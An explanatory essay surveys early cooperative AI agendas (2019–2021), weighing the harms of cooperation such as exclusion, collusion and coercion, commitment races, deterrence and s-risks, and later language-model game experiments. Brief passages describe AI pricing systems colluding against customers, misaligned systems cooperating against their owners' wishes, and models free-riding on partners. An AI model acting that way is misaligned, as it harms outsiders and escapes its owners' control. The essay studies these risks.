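# How early research agendas on cooperative AI treated the downsides of cooperation, 2019 to 2021

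## The founding documents and the ideas they share

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people who use them, can reach results that are good for all of them and avoid wasteful conflict. It took shape between 2019 and 2021, when a few small groups of researchers published long lists of problems that they wanted others to work on. Cooperation helps those who cooperate, almost by definition, but it can hurt everybody else. Firms that fix prices together are cooperating, and so are members of a criminal gang. The founders of the field saw this problem, but they gave it very different amounts of space.

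### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

The best known is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They had a first draft in August 2019 and released the paper on 15 December 2020. They wrote for AI researchers, especially those in machine learning, who they thought spent too much effort on games like chess and Go, where one side can gain only what the other loses. They checked this impression with a rough method, sorting papers by keyword and counting citations. In machine learning papers, about 10–15% of citations of multi-agent work were to work on purely competitive situations, compared with 2% in economics papers.

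The other main document is Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Effective Altruism Foundation began posting it in parts on online forums in December 2019. In March 2020 the people behind the foundation dropped its brand and renamed their research institute the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020). The Center's website dates the agenda to January 2020, so later writers cite it under either year.

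Clifton aimed to avoid conflict between "transformative" AI systems, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Center on Long-Term Risk intended the agenda mainly for people already working on AI safety and strategy, with academics as a secondary audience. The center wanted to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), but it expected the questions to matter to people with other priorities too.

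*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), came between these two and is dated 11 June 2020. Andrew Critch worked at Berkeley and David Krueger in Montréal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction, and discussed 29 research directions in light of that goal. Many of these concern situations with several AI systems or several owners. Dafoe and colleagues mention "a recent research agenda from the AI safety community" in a footnote, with the citation key CK20, which fits Critch and Krueger but not Clifton.

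Meanwhile Dafoe and eight others were organising a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, the large annual machine learning conference. They circulated a statement of aims to possible co-organisers from 4 June 2020, published it on 1 September and held the workshop on 12 December. In the full statement, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) hosts, they asked researchers to study "the potential downsides of cooperative skills—such as exclusion, collusion, and coercion". So the three harms were on the field's public agenda more than three months before the final version of *Open Problems*. The shorter text on the conference's own page, *Cooperative AI*, by Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, is nearly the same but lacks the sentence about these harms.

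In 2021, four of the *Open Problems* authors published a commentary in *Nature* with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The University of Waterloo announced it on 6 May in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). A new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, started that year with $15 million to fund work on the problems in the paper, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) page on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A second NeurIPS workshop took place on 14 December 2021.

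By then the two main groups had grown closer. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, covered the *Nature* commentary and the Center on Long-Term Risk's recent work in the same issue. He described the Center's theme as cooperative AI with a focus on averting s-risks. A paper that Dafoe and Clifton co-authored for the second workshop examined what happens when agents disagree about which norms are fair.

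### How much they wrote about the downsides

Dafoe and colleagues devoted about three of their paper's roughly thirty pages of main text to the downsides of cooperation. They sorted the possible harms into three kinds. First, skill at cooperating can hurt people outside the cooperating group or undermine useful competition. Second, research on cooperation can improve the skills needed for coercion as a by-product. Third, cooperation often depends on coercion or competition, as when a contract works because a court will punish whoever breaks it. It may therefore be hard to teach an AI system one without the other. They still expected large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm.

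Clifton's agenda covers the subject in one five-sentence paragraph, section 2.5, where he raises two worries. Better understanding of how to make commitments believable might make threats more common and more effective. Naively applying idealised models of rational behaviour might also do damage, as some critics think it did in Cold War strategy.

Clifton was more careful than the page count suggests. His whole agenda is about threats and destructive conflict, and a few pages before section 2.5 he asks what the main downsides of a greater ability to commit would be. But he hardly discusses harm to outsiders. His central term, "cooperation failure", refers to potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions among actors who have transformative AI: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over a long time. A smoothly run cartel fits this definition poorly,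 because its members waste nothing in their dealings with each other.

Critch and Krueger took a third approach and attached a short "Consideration of Side Effects" to each of their 29 research directions. They explain that if they had kept only directions without possible bad effects, the result "would have been a very empty document".

The call for the second workshop, which the organisers published in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), is about how to give AI systems reasons to cooperate and how to help them coordinate once they have those reasons. It no longer mentions exclusion, collusion or coercion. This is only weak evidence of what the organisers believed, since a call for papers is an advertisement and need not cover all their views. The Foundation later returned to the subject in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), which names miscoordination,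 conflict and collusion as the three main ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong.

### Joint welfare and mixed motives

Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, a state or an AI system. Joint welfare is how well the agents do as a group.

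In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as a set of actions from which all the players benefit, when they could have ended up with something worse. This is close to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They also mention a weaker standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers. A deal in which one party gains 5 and the other loses 1 meets only the weaker standard. Under both standards, only gains and losses to members of the group count.

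The room for cooperation depends on how far the agents' interests agree. Their interests can range from full agreement, where whatever is good for one is good for all, to full conflict, where whatever one gains another loses. Most real situations are *mixed-motive*, meaning that interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first.

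Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. With three players, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of them can usually gain by cooperating, "if only against the third player". They offer this as evidence that chances to cooperate are everywhere. The three-player case is also the simplest possible case of exclusion, since the two players who cooperate do so against the third.

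### Three games

Both main documents use the same three small games to show how cooperation fails. In each game two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in Clifton's agenda, with the first player's payoff given first:

| Game | Both cooperate | First cooperates, second defects | First defects, second cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
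| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| Chicken | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists predict what players will do by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does one point better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players then get −2, though both would have got −1 by cooperating. Political scientists have described arms races in these terms.

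In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve (cooperate). There are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but if both go straight, each expecting the other to swerve, they crash and lose 10 each.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and the best result for both. Hunting hares is also an equilibrium, and a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt the stag will choose the hare.

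Clifton borrows two quantities from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache that separate the games neatly. *Greed* is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. *Fear* is what a player saves by defecting against someone who defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both (1 and 1), Chicken has greed only (1 and −9), and the Stag Hunt has fear only (−1 and 1). For a game to count as a social dilemma at least one of the two must be positive. Mutual cooperation must also beat mutual defection, beat cooperating alone, and beat taking turns at exploiting each other. (Clifton's Chicken doesn't quite pass that last test: taking turns gives each player an average of 0, the same as mutual cooperation. Nothing in his argument depends on it.)

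Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. With these payoffs, each driver swerves 90% of the time, so they crash in one game out of a hundred on average. That chance is small, but it exists even though both drivers are acting rationally, and Clifton is concerned with cases where the crash is a catastrophe.

The games need different remedies. Talking may be enough in the Stag Hunt, since a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag. It helps less in Chicken, where both drivers will announce that they are going straight. It doesn't help at all in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant and still do better by defecting.

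### Credible commitment

A *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe, does help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose one player binds herself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other player then gets −1 if he cooperates and −2 if he defects, so he cooperates.

The documents share this emphasis because they draw on the same theory. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war, although both would be better off settling, mainly for one of three reasons: they can't trust each other to keep to the terms, they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or they are fighting over something that can't be divided. Clifton bases his account of conflict on this list but doubts that indivisible stakes matter much. Dafoe and colleagues also trace failures of cooperation to problems of information and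 commitment, and Fearon gave a keynote at the 2020 workshop.

Dafoe and colleagues present commitment as a way out of Chicken, while Clifton sees a danger in it. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other's best reply is to swerve, and nobody crashes. But whoever commits first gets 1 and leaves the other with −1, so both drivers have a reason to throw out their steering wheels as early as possible. If both do, they lose 10 each. Clifton calls this a *commitment race*, a term he takes from Daniel Kokotajlo, and worries that AI systems or their owners might similarly rush to commit to carrying out threats. Both descriptions are correct, because the outcome depends on whether one or both players can commit, and on whether each can see in time what the other has done.

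### Whose preferences count

Dafoe and colleagues wanted to define the field precisely, so that "cooperative AI" would not come to mean any AI that is good in general. They therefore distinguished it from *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system want what its owner intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that works for them, whereas cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems, between parties whose interests all deserve consideration. They write that alignment is "largely outside" the field because cooperative AI "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given".

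This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves open which agents to include. The paper describes the problem of improving joint welfare as fairly well defined "for any given situation and set of agents", so someone has to choose the agents before the definition can be applied.

Suppose two delivery companies each use an AI system to set prices, and each system does exactly what its owner wants. The systems settle on high prices and both companies earn more. This is successful cooperation if we count only the companies as the agents, but it may well not be if we include their customers. If the systems are instead badly aligned and help each other achieve something neither owner wants, that is cooperation between the systems but not between the owners.

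Dafoe and colleagues clearly had people's interests in mind, and part of their paper takes the view of a social planner who cares about a whole population. But their definition does not require this concern, and an AI system could fully meet the definition while serving a very small group.

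## The case that widely shared cooperative skill does more good than harm

Joint welfare covers only the members of a group, so Dafoe and colleagues needed a further argument for why more cooperative skill should be good for the world as a whole. *Open Problems* gives one in about a page near its end, under the name "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". *Cooperative competence* is its term for the skills of understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions, which help agents reach joint gains. The hypothesis is that "large and broadly distributed" increases in these skills tend to be "on net, broadly welfare improving".

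The hypothesis doesn't apply if a single company or government gets the skills. "On net" allows for some people to lose, so the standard is closer to Kaldor-Hicks efficiency than to a Pareto improvement. Dafoe and colleagues don't explain why the increase has to be large. Perhaps a small improvement mostly helps pairs and small groups, which are the easiest to organise and leave the most people outside, while a large one can bring in everybody affected. If so, that is awkward, because a large increase would probably come through small ones.

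They offer the hypothesis "as a baseline" and ask when the harms of exclusion and coercion outweigh the benefits, whether the answer depends on how power is distributed, and whether economists and AI researchers could together work out when restricting cooperation is good for society. Although they don't present the hypothesis as an established result, it is their main answer to the harms they had just listed, and they support it with two theoretical arguments and one empirical one.

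### Gains to the cooperators and losses to everyone else

The first argument is that greater cooperation, by definition, makes the cooperators better off. Dafoe and colleagues call this the first-order effect, and harm to outsiders arises only as a second-order effect. They find it plausible that the first-order gains will often outweigh the harm in total if cooperative skills are widely shared, though this depends on the social context and the kind of skill.

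The term "second-order" describes where an effect comes in a chain of causes, not how large it is. Suppose two villages on a river can build a dam if they work together. Each gains 3, and a third village downstream loses 10. Cooperation by definition benefits the two villages, which gain 6 in total, but the world is worse off by 4.

The best reply depends on cooperative skill being "broadly distributed". If the village downstream is also good at cooperating, it can join the talks. It could offer the other two villages a total of 8 to leave the river alone. They would get 4 each instead of 3, and the downstream village would lose 8 instead of 10, so all three would prefer this deal to the dam. This follows Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights. On this view, more skill reduces exclusion because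 more people can take part in the bargaining.

This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, the third village is still 8 worse off than before its neighbours learned to build dams together. Total welfare is back where it started, so the new skill has only moved welfare from one village to the other two. Second, those two villages now have a reason to propose dams they don't want. The deal fully protects the third village only if it already had a right to the water.

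The other weakness is that some of those affected, such as future generations and animals, can't bargain. A million customers who each lose a little when firms fix prices could bargain in principle, but each has too little at stake to bother. The argument is therefore strongest where everyone affected can take part and is in a position to refuse a bad deal. Many cases don't meet these conditions, and widespread cooperative skill among AI systems or their owners doesn't by itself change that.

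### Whether gains in coercive skill cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues accept that research on cooperation may also make agents better at coercion, because the skills overlap. Their second argument is that this matters less than it seems, because mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. When two chess players both train, neither gains much on the other. Gains in cooperative skill, by contrast, add up and may reinforce each other, since each agent benefits when the others become better at cooperating.

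Dafoe and colleagues say the argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. Even there, the gains don't cancel completely, because both sides spend time and effort improving. Two firms that hire ever better lawyers to sue each other may end up where they began, except that both have paid legal fees. For coercion that destroys things, Dafoe and colleagues appeal to deterrence, arguing that nuclear weapons have not increased destruction because the leaders who have them became much less aggressive towards each other.

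The game of Chicken shows how this can work. In the version in the previous section, each driver loses 10 in a crash. This loss, L, represents how much harm the two sides can do to each other. If only one driver swerves, that driver still loses 1 and the other gains 1.

Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Swerving then has an average payoff of −p. Going straight has an average payoff of (1 − p) − pL, because the driver gains 1 if the other swerves and loses L if not. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, these two payoffs must be equal, so p = 1/L. Both drivers go straight with probability 1/L², and each then loses L, so each driver's expected loss from crashes is 1/L.

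Raising L from 10 to 100 therefore cuts the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.01. A crash is ten times as bad but a hundredth as likely, because both drivers are more careful. This is a simple example of the deterrence argument, which is correct on these assumptions.

The assumptions leave out accidents. Suppose that in one game out of a thousand the drivers crash whatever they decide, because the brakes fail or somebody misreads a radar screen. The drivers can't do anything about this, so it doesn't change how often they go straight. But the loss from accidents is 0.001 × L, and it grows as crashes get worse:

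| Crash cost L | Chance that each driver goes straight | Expected loss from chosen crashes | Expected loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

When L rises from 10 to 100, the loss from chosen crashes falls by 0.09 and the loss from accidents rises by 0.09, which cancels the whole benefit of deterrence. The total loss is lowest when L is about 32, and beyond that more destructive power increases it. (The totals ignore the tiny overlap between the two kinds of crash.) The exact figures mean little because the accident rate is invented, but for any accident rate that stays above zero, there is a point beyond which more destructive power adds more loss from accidents than it prevents through deterrence.

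A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the accident rate could fall. Better communication is a cooperative skill, and two sides who talk can clear up false alarms. But if the possible damage grows tenfold, the accident rate must fall to a tenth of its earlier level to keep the expected loss from accidents the same.

Evidence on this is thin, because the nuclear example covers only one history. By the time *Open Problems* appeared, the world had gone about seventy years with more than one nuclear power and no nuclear war between them. If the risk of such a war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for seventy years would have been about 49%. At 2% a year it would have been about 24%. So the peaceful record is consistent with deterrence being safe, but also with the world having been moderately lucky. It is evidence against much higher risks, such as 5% or 10% a year. The record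 also makes deterrence look slightly safer than it is, because people are less likely to be writing papers about deterrence in histories where it failed.

The argument so far assumes that both sides improve equally. If only one chess player trains, the gains don't cancel out. The random equilibrium in Chicken gives an odd answer for this case. Suppose one driver now loses 100 in a crash while the other still loses 10. By the same equations, the driver with more to lose goes straight 10% of the time and the other only 1%. This would mean that a weak country bullies a strong one because it is weak, which few people would expect. The two sides seem more likely to avoid crashes by settling into the equilibrium in which the weaker side always gives way.

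Gains from AI might also stay unequal for longer than gains from nuclear weapons did. In the newsletter issue where Rohin Shah discussed cooperative AI, a contributor summarised a paper by Waqar Zaidi and others on early attempts to bring nuclear technology under international control. According to that summary, the advantage from nuclear weapons levelled off once countries had second-strike capability, meaning they could still retaliate after being attacked, but the advantage from advanced AI might not level off. In that case both sides could keep improving while the gap between them grew, and the comparison with chess would no longer hold.

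The word "broadly" in the hypothesis is meant to exclude such cases. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less useful, because researchers who publish a method can't control who has the computing power and staff to use it.

### The record of evolution and history

Dafoe and colleagues' empirical argument is that large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic or hostile ones. Biologists speak of "major transitions", in which separate organisms joined to form a larger whole. Simple cells without a nucleus gave rise to complex cells, single cells to many-celled bodies, and individuals to colonies such as those of ants. Human societies show a similar trend, from tribes to cities, then territorial states, then global trade. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better cooperative skills will plausibly favour cooperation that is larger, more inclusive and good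 for more people.

One objection is that this record includes only survivors. We see the cities that absorbed the tribes around them, but we know little about how those tribes felt about it. Just before making this argument, Dafoe and colleagues write that competition between groups plausibly drove all the major transitions. If so, groups became more cooperative internally partly because this helped them beat other groups. Any calculation of net welfare should include the losses of the beaten groups, which a list of successful structures leaves out.

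Cooperation can also be effective without being good for the members. A body succeeds through cooperation among its cells, but it works partly because cells die when the body needs them to. Most worker ants never reproduce. An empire can last for centuries on slave labour. The size and survival of these structures are weak evidence about the welfare of their members.

A weaker form of the argument is still plausible. The structures that prevailed in the past are a reasonable place to start when predicting which will prevail in the future. Larger groups also leave fewer people outside, and none if they include everyone. Parasites need something productive to live on, which limits how far they can replace it. But parasites have never gone away, and the move to larger-scale cooperation took a very long time and involved a great deal of destruction. Someone who accepts the trend could still expect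 the next step to go badly for the people who live through it.

### The *Nature* commentary and Shah's assessment

The 2021 *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, took the case for the field to a wider audience. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, the danger comes from AI with too little cooperative skill, because systems that "engage poorly with humans" could fail to bring the expected benefits and could disastrously disrupt personal and social relationships. Neither this summary nor Shah's mentions exclusion, collusion or coercion, although both are short and a university's news page is a poor place to look for caveats.

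The Waterloo summary includes a testable claim by Dafoe and his co-authors that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If they were right, making AI systems more generally intelligent would not be enough to make them good at cooperating.

Shah considered how the commentary bore on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and saw three ways the research might help. AI systems better at cooperating in general should be less likely to run into problems such as conflict, failed bargaining and commitment races. Systems better at cooperating with humans should be easier to align with their owners and should also get on better with other people. Finally, AI that helped others cooperate could reduce the risks from nuclear war, climate change and dangerous pandemics.

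Shah agreed that all three, if achieved, would make the world better "in expectation", and he linked to some opposing arguments. He was most hopeful about helping others to cooperate, and thought the other two were almost special cases of it. He was less sure about the methods. The commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn together by trial and error. Shah thought it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to adjust it to be cooperative.

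Shah's agreement gives the hypothesis less support than it might appear to. He was judging good outcomes, such as fewer conflicts and failed bargains, assuming somebody achieves them, whereas the hypothesis is about skills, which agents can also use for other things. And because "in expectation" means on average across all possible outcomes, someone can agree with Shah and still worry a good deal about the worst cases.

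### Tests with language models in 2025 and 2026

When *Open Problems* appeared, nobody could test the hypothesis on AI agents that negotiate in ordinary language. By 2025 researchers were having such agents play the games that economists use to study people. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis as a whole, but several experiments bear on parts of it.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, studied what happens when agents get better at reasoning. They used a public goods game in which four players can each keep points or put them into a common pool, which the experimenters double and share equally. A player who contributes one point gets back half a point, but the group gets two, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes. Li and Shirado formed groups from every possible mixture of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model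 o1, and had each mixture play the ten-round game 100 times.

Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, because it kept its points while its partners contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less. With two of each, the share of cooperative choices began at 57.5% and ended below half. So the more capable model did better than its partners and made the group poorer. This looks much like a Prisoner's Dilemma between the people who choose which model to use. (It may not be quite one, since earning more than one's partners is not the same as earning more than one would have by cooperating.)

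This fits the *Nature* commentary well, though it seems to count against the hypothesis, because o1 had reasoning ability without much cooperative competence. Reasoning also doesn't always reduce cooperation. In single games, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it. It cooperated 96 times out of 100 with extended thinking and 100 without in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 93 times with and 99 without in the public goods game. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated only 3 times out of 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The way a developer trains a model evidently matters a lot. All of these models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

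Even when agents do cooperate, they don't always end up better off. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game with seven copies of the same model over 15 rounds. In each round the agents could join an institution whose members reward or punish each other. A reward costs the giver one token and brings the receiver one. A punishment also costs one token, but it takes three from the agent punished. If everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens and nobody punishes, each agent gets 52 tokens a round, and if nobody contributes each gets 40. These are some of the results:

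| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0.00 | 48.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0.50 | 41.40 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 0.60 | 39.83 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 0.88 | 36.95 |

GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost seven fewer tokens per round. The o3-mini agents contributed more than twice as much as the o1-mini agents but still earned less, and they ended with less than they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment is the likely reason, since each punishment destroys four tokens in total. Dafoe and colleagues had written that cooperation often depends on punishment, but these groups spent tokens on it and had gained little by the end.

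A theoretical result supports the same distinction between cooperation and welfare. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) examines how an outside planner might pay agents to cooperate. The cheapest scheme that gets agents to cooperate often enough can differ considerably from the scheme that leaves the population best off, once the planner counts the cost of the payments and their effect on everyone. Judging whether cooperative skill does good therefore requires measuring welfare directly rather than counting cooperative acts.

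Bargaining experiments bear on the claim that unequal gains don't cancel. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents bargaining over supplies with private information, more capable agents created more total value, and the weaker models made most of the unsafe agreements. This supports the first argument for the hypothesis. But the split depended heavily on which company had made each model, and this could outweigh the effect of capability. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), people with weaker agents lost significant amounts of money to people with stronger ones. Capable agents can thus increase the total value while some users become poorer, which the words "on net" in the hypothesis allow for.

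Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what the other party in a negotiation wanted. These agents understood the information early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often made concessions for which they got little in return, and the opening offers largely determined the result. So understanding an opponent, one of the skills that might serve coercion, gave these agents no dependable advantage. That is mildly reassuring about the models of early 2026, but better training could teach agents to use such information better.

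The results are more encouraging when people and AI agents interact. In the mathematical model in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), fairness spreads from AI agents to people, although it may take many agents. Proposers make offers to receivers, and people tend to copy successful strategies. When copying depends only weakly on success, a single AI receiver is enough to make all the human players fair. When people copy success very closely, it takes about 58. AI proposers are less effective on their own but can replace some of the AI receivers, so 20 receivers and 38 proposers together have the same effect as 58 receivers.

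People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* reports an experiment with 1,152 people that gave AI agents a selfish, cooperative or fair character. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did. They sometimes broke their promises, as the human players did, but still established cooperation as a norm. This weakens the idea that cooperative behaviour automatically reinforces itself, since whether it does depends on how others respond.

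None of this work provides much evidence about how cooperation affects people outside the cooperating group, sometimes because the study design excludes them. For example, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses social situations in which an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains for others as well. It scores agents by how many members of the population play jointly cooperative strategies, which avoids the hard problem of comparing one agent's welfare with another's. This is a sensible way to measure cooperative ability, but it can't show whether the ability does net good, because nobody in these situations profits by cooperating at a third party's expense.

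A direct test of the hypothesis would need a population in which some agents can gain at the expense of others who are absent from the negotiation. Researchers would raise everyone's cooperative skill equally and add up the welfare of all those affected, then repeat the test with unequal increases. The science behind such a test is still at an early stage. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) write that it "remains poorly understood" how intelligent actors in complex environments come to improve their well-being jointly. Two of the coauthors, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, had endorsed the hypothesis five years earlier.

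## The case for aiming to avoid catastrophic conflict

Dafoe and colleagues asked whether cooperative skill does good on balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk started with the worst outcomes of powerful parties failing to cooperate and looked for ways to prevent them. Clifton describes the goal of the Center's agenda as "preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation" among transformative AI systems, which is narrower than making them better at cooperating in general.

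### Suffering and threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk explained in its preface to the online version of the agenda that s-risks could come from malice, accidents or conflict. It considered those from conflict among the most important, and thought that few people were working on them even though something could be done about them. It worried especially about threats "against altruistic values" by powerful AI agents or people using AI, which it thought might be among the largest sources of suffering in expectation.

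A threat has to endanger something its target cares about. A blackmailer can threaten a miser's money, but puts more pressure on an altruist by threatening to harm other people or animals. If a blackmailer with very powerful technology carries out the threat, there may be a great many victims, and they may have had no part in the dispute.

Rohin Shah, commenting under the preface, saw few plausible routes to an s-risk other than conflict. He argued that an AI system that didn't care about people either way would have little reason to want them to suffer rather than not exist, but that a conflict could give it one. Another commenter objected that if a civilisation spanning many galaxies spent 0.01% of its resources on simulations that contained suffering, such as very realistic video games, there would be more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Shah agreed, and said he had meant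 the biggest s-risks, where something deliberately produces suffering on a wide scale.

The disagreement came partly from the definition. At first the Center defined s-risks by comparison with all the suffering on Earth so far. A reader pointed out that if humanity settled many planets, each no worse than Earth is today, that might count as an s-risk. The Center then changed the definition so that an s-risk has to be large compared with expected future suffering, counting only the part that people can influence. This makes reducing s-risks almost automatically a top priority for anyone who mainly wants less suffering in the long run, provided that somebody can do something about them.

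The moral view behind this is older than the agenda. The introductory essays on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website include *The case for suffering-focused ethics* and *Risks of astronomical suffering: a neglected priority*. Suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering. A related term, "downside-focused", describes any view on which preventing very bad futures matters more in practice than bringing about very good ones. Someone who values happiness may still hold a downside-focused view, for example because they think the worst possible futures are much worse than the best ones are good.

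### Why rational parties fight

Clifton took three reasons for war from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and each explains how two sides can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose two sides can either agree on how to split $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each, so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Such deals exist as long as war costs something and neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.

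Private information can hide settlements that both sides would prefer to war. If each side is sure that it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and the $100 at stake isn't enough to give both that much. Fearon argued that two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances, so if they disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each side gets a better deal by appearing stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can trust what the other says.

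The other main obstacle is commitment, since both sides may see a good deal and still have no way to make it binding.

Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but he doubted that these explained many wars, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Presumably nobody suggested in 1870 that two princes take turns as king of Spain, but Fearon attributed this to politics and custom rather than to the nature of a throne.

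Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisible stakes don't explain war at all. Two sides fighting over something indivisible would both do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. If they fight anyway, it is because they can't trust the loser to accept the lottery's result, which is a commitment problem. Powell concluded that there were two rational explanations for war instead of three, and Clifton's agenda follows him.

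### Settling a war by simulation

Clifton turns Powell's argument into an example about two countries and a disputed territory. Let the territory be worth 10 to each country. Let the stronger country have a 60% chance of winning a war that costs each side 3. These are the payoffs, with the stronger country's first:

| | Weaker surrenders | Weaker fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger surrenders** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
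| **Stronger fights** | 10, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both fight, the stronger country gets 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 on average, and the weaker gets 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. Each does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so they go to war.

Now suppose both countries trust a computer simulation of the war, which the stronger country wins 60% of the time. They run it once and give the whole territory to the winner. On average, the stronger country gets 6 and the weaker gets 4. Each does better by 3 than if they had fought, because it avoids the cost of the war.

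The simulation doesn't remove the two remaining causes of war. The countries have to agree on the 60%, which may mean revealing military secrets, and the loser has to accept the result. A country that loses the simulation gets nothing, while starting a real war would still bring it 3 or 1 on average, depending on which country it is, so it would be tempted to attack.

The simulation benefits both countries only if they would otherwise have fought. If war reduced each side's payoff by 5, the weaker country would get −1 from fighting and would do better to surrender. The stronger country would then get all 10 and would have no reason to accept a simulation worth 6.

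If the territory can be divided, a 6–4 split works better than a lottery. Neither side then gains by attacking, because war would bring only 3 or 1, so they don't need to trust each other. Divisible stakes therefore seem to solve the commitment problem too, though Clifton, replying to a reader who raised a similar point online, said that this fails when one side expects to become stronger.

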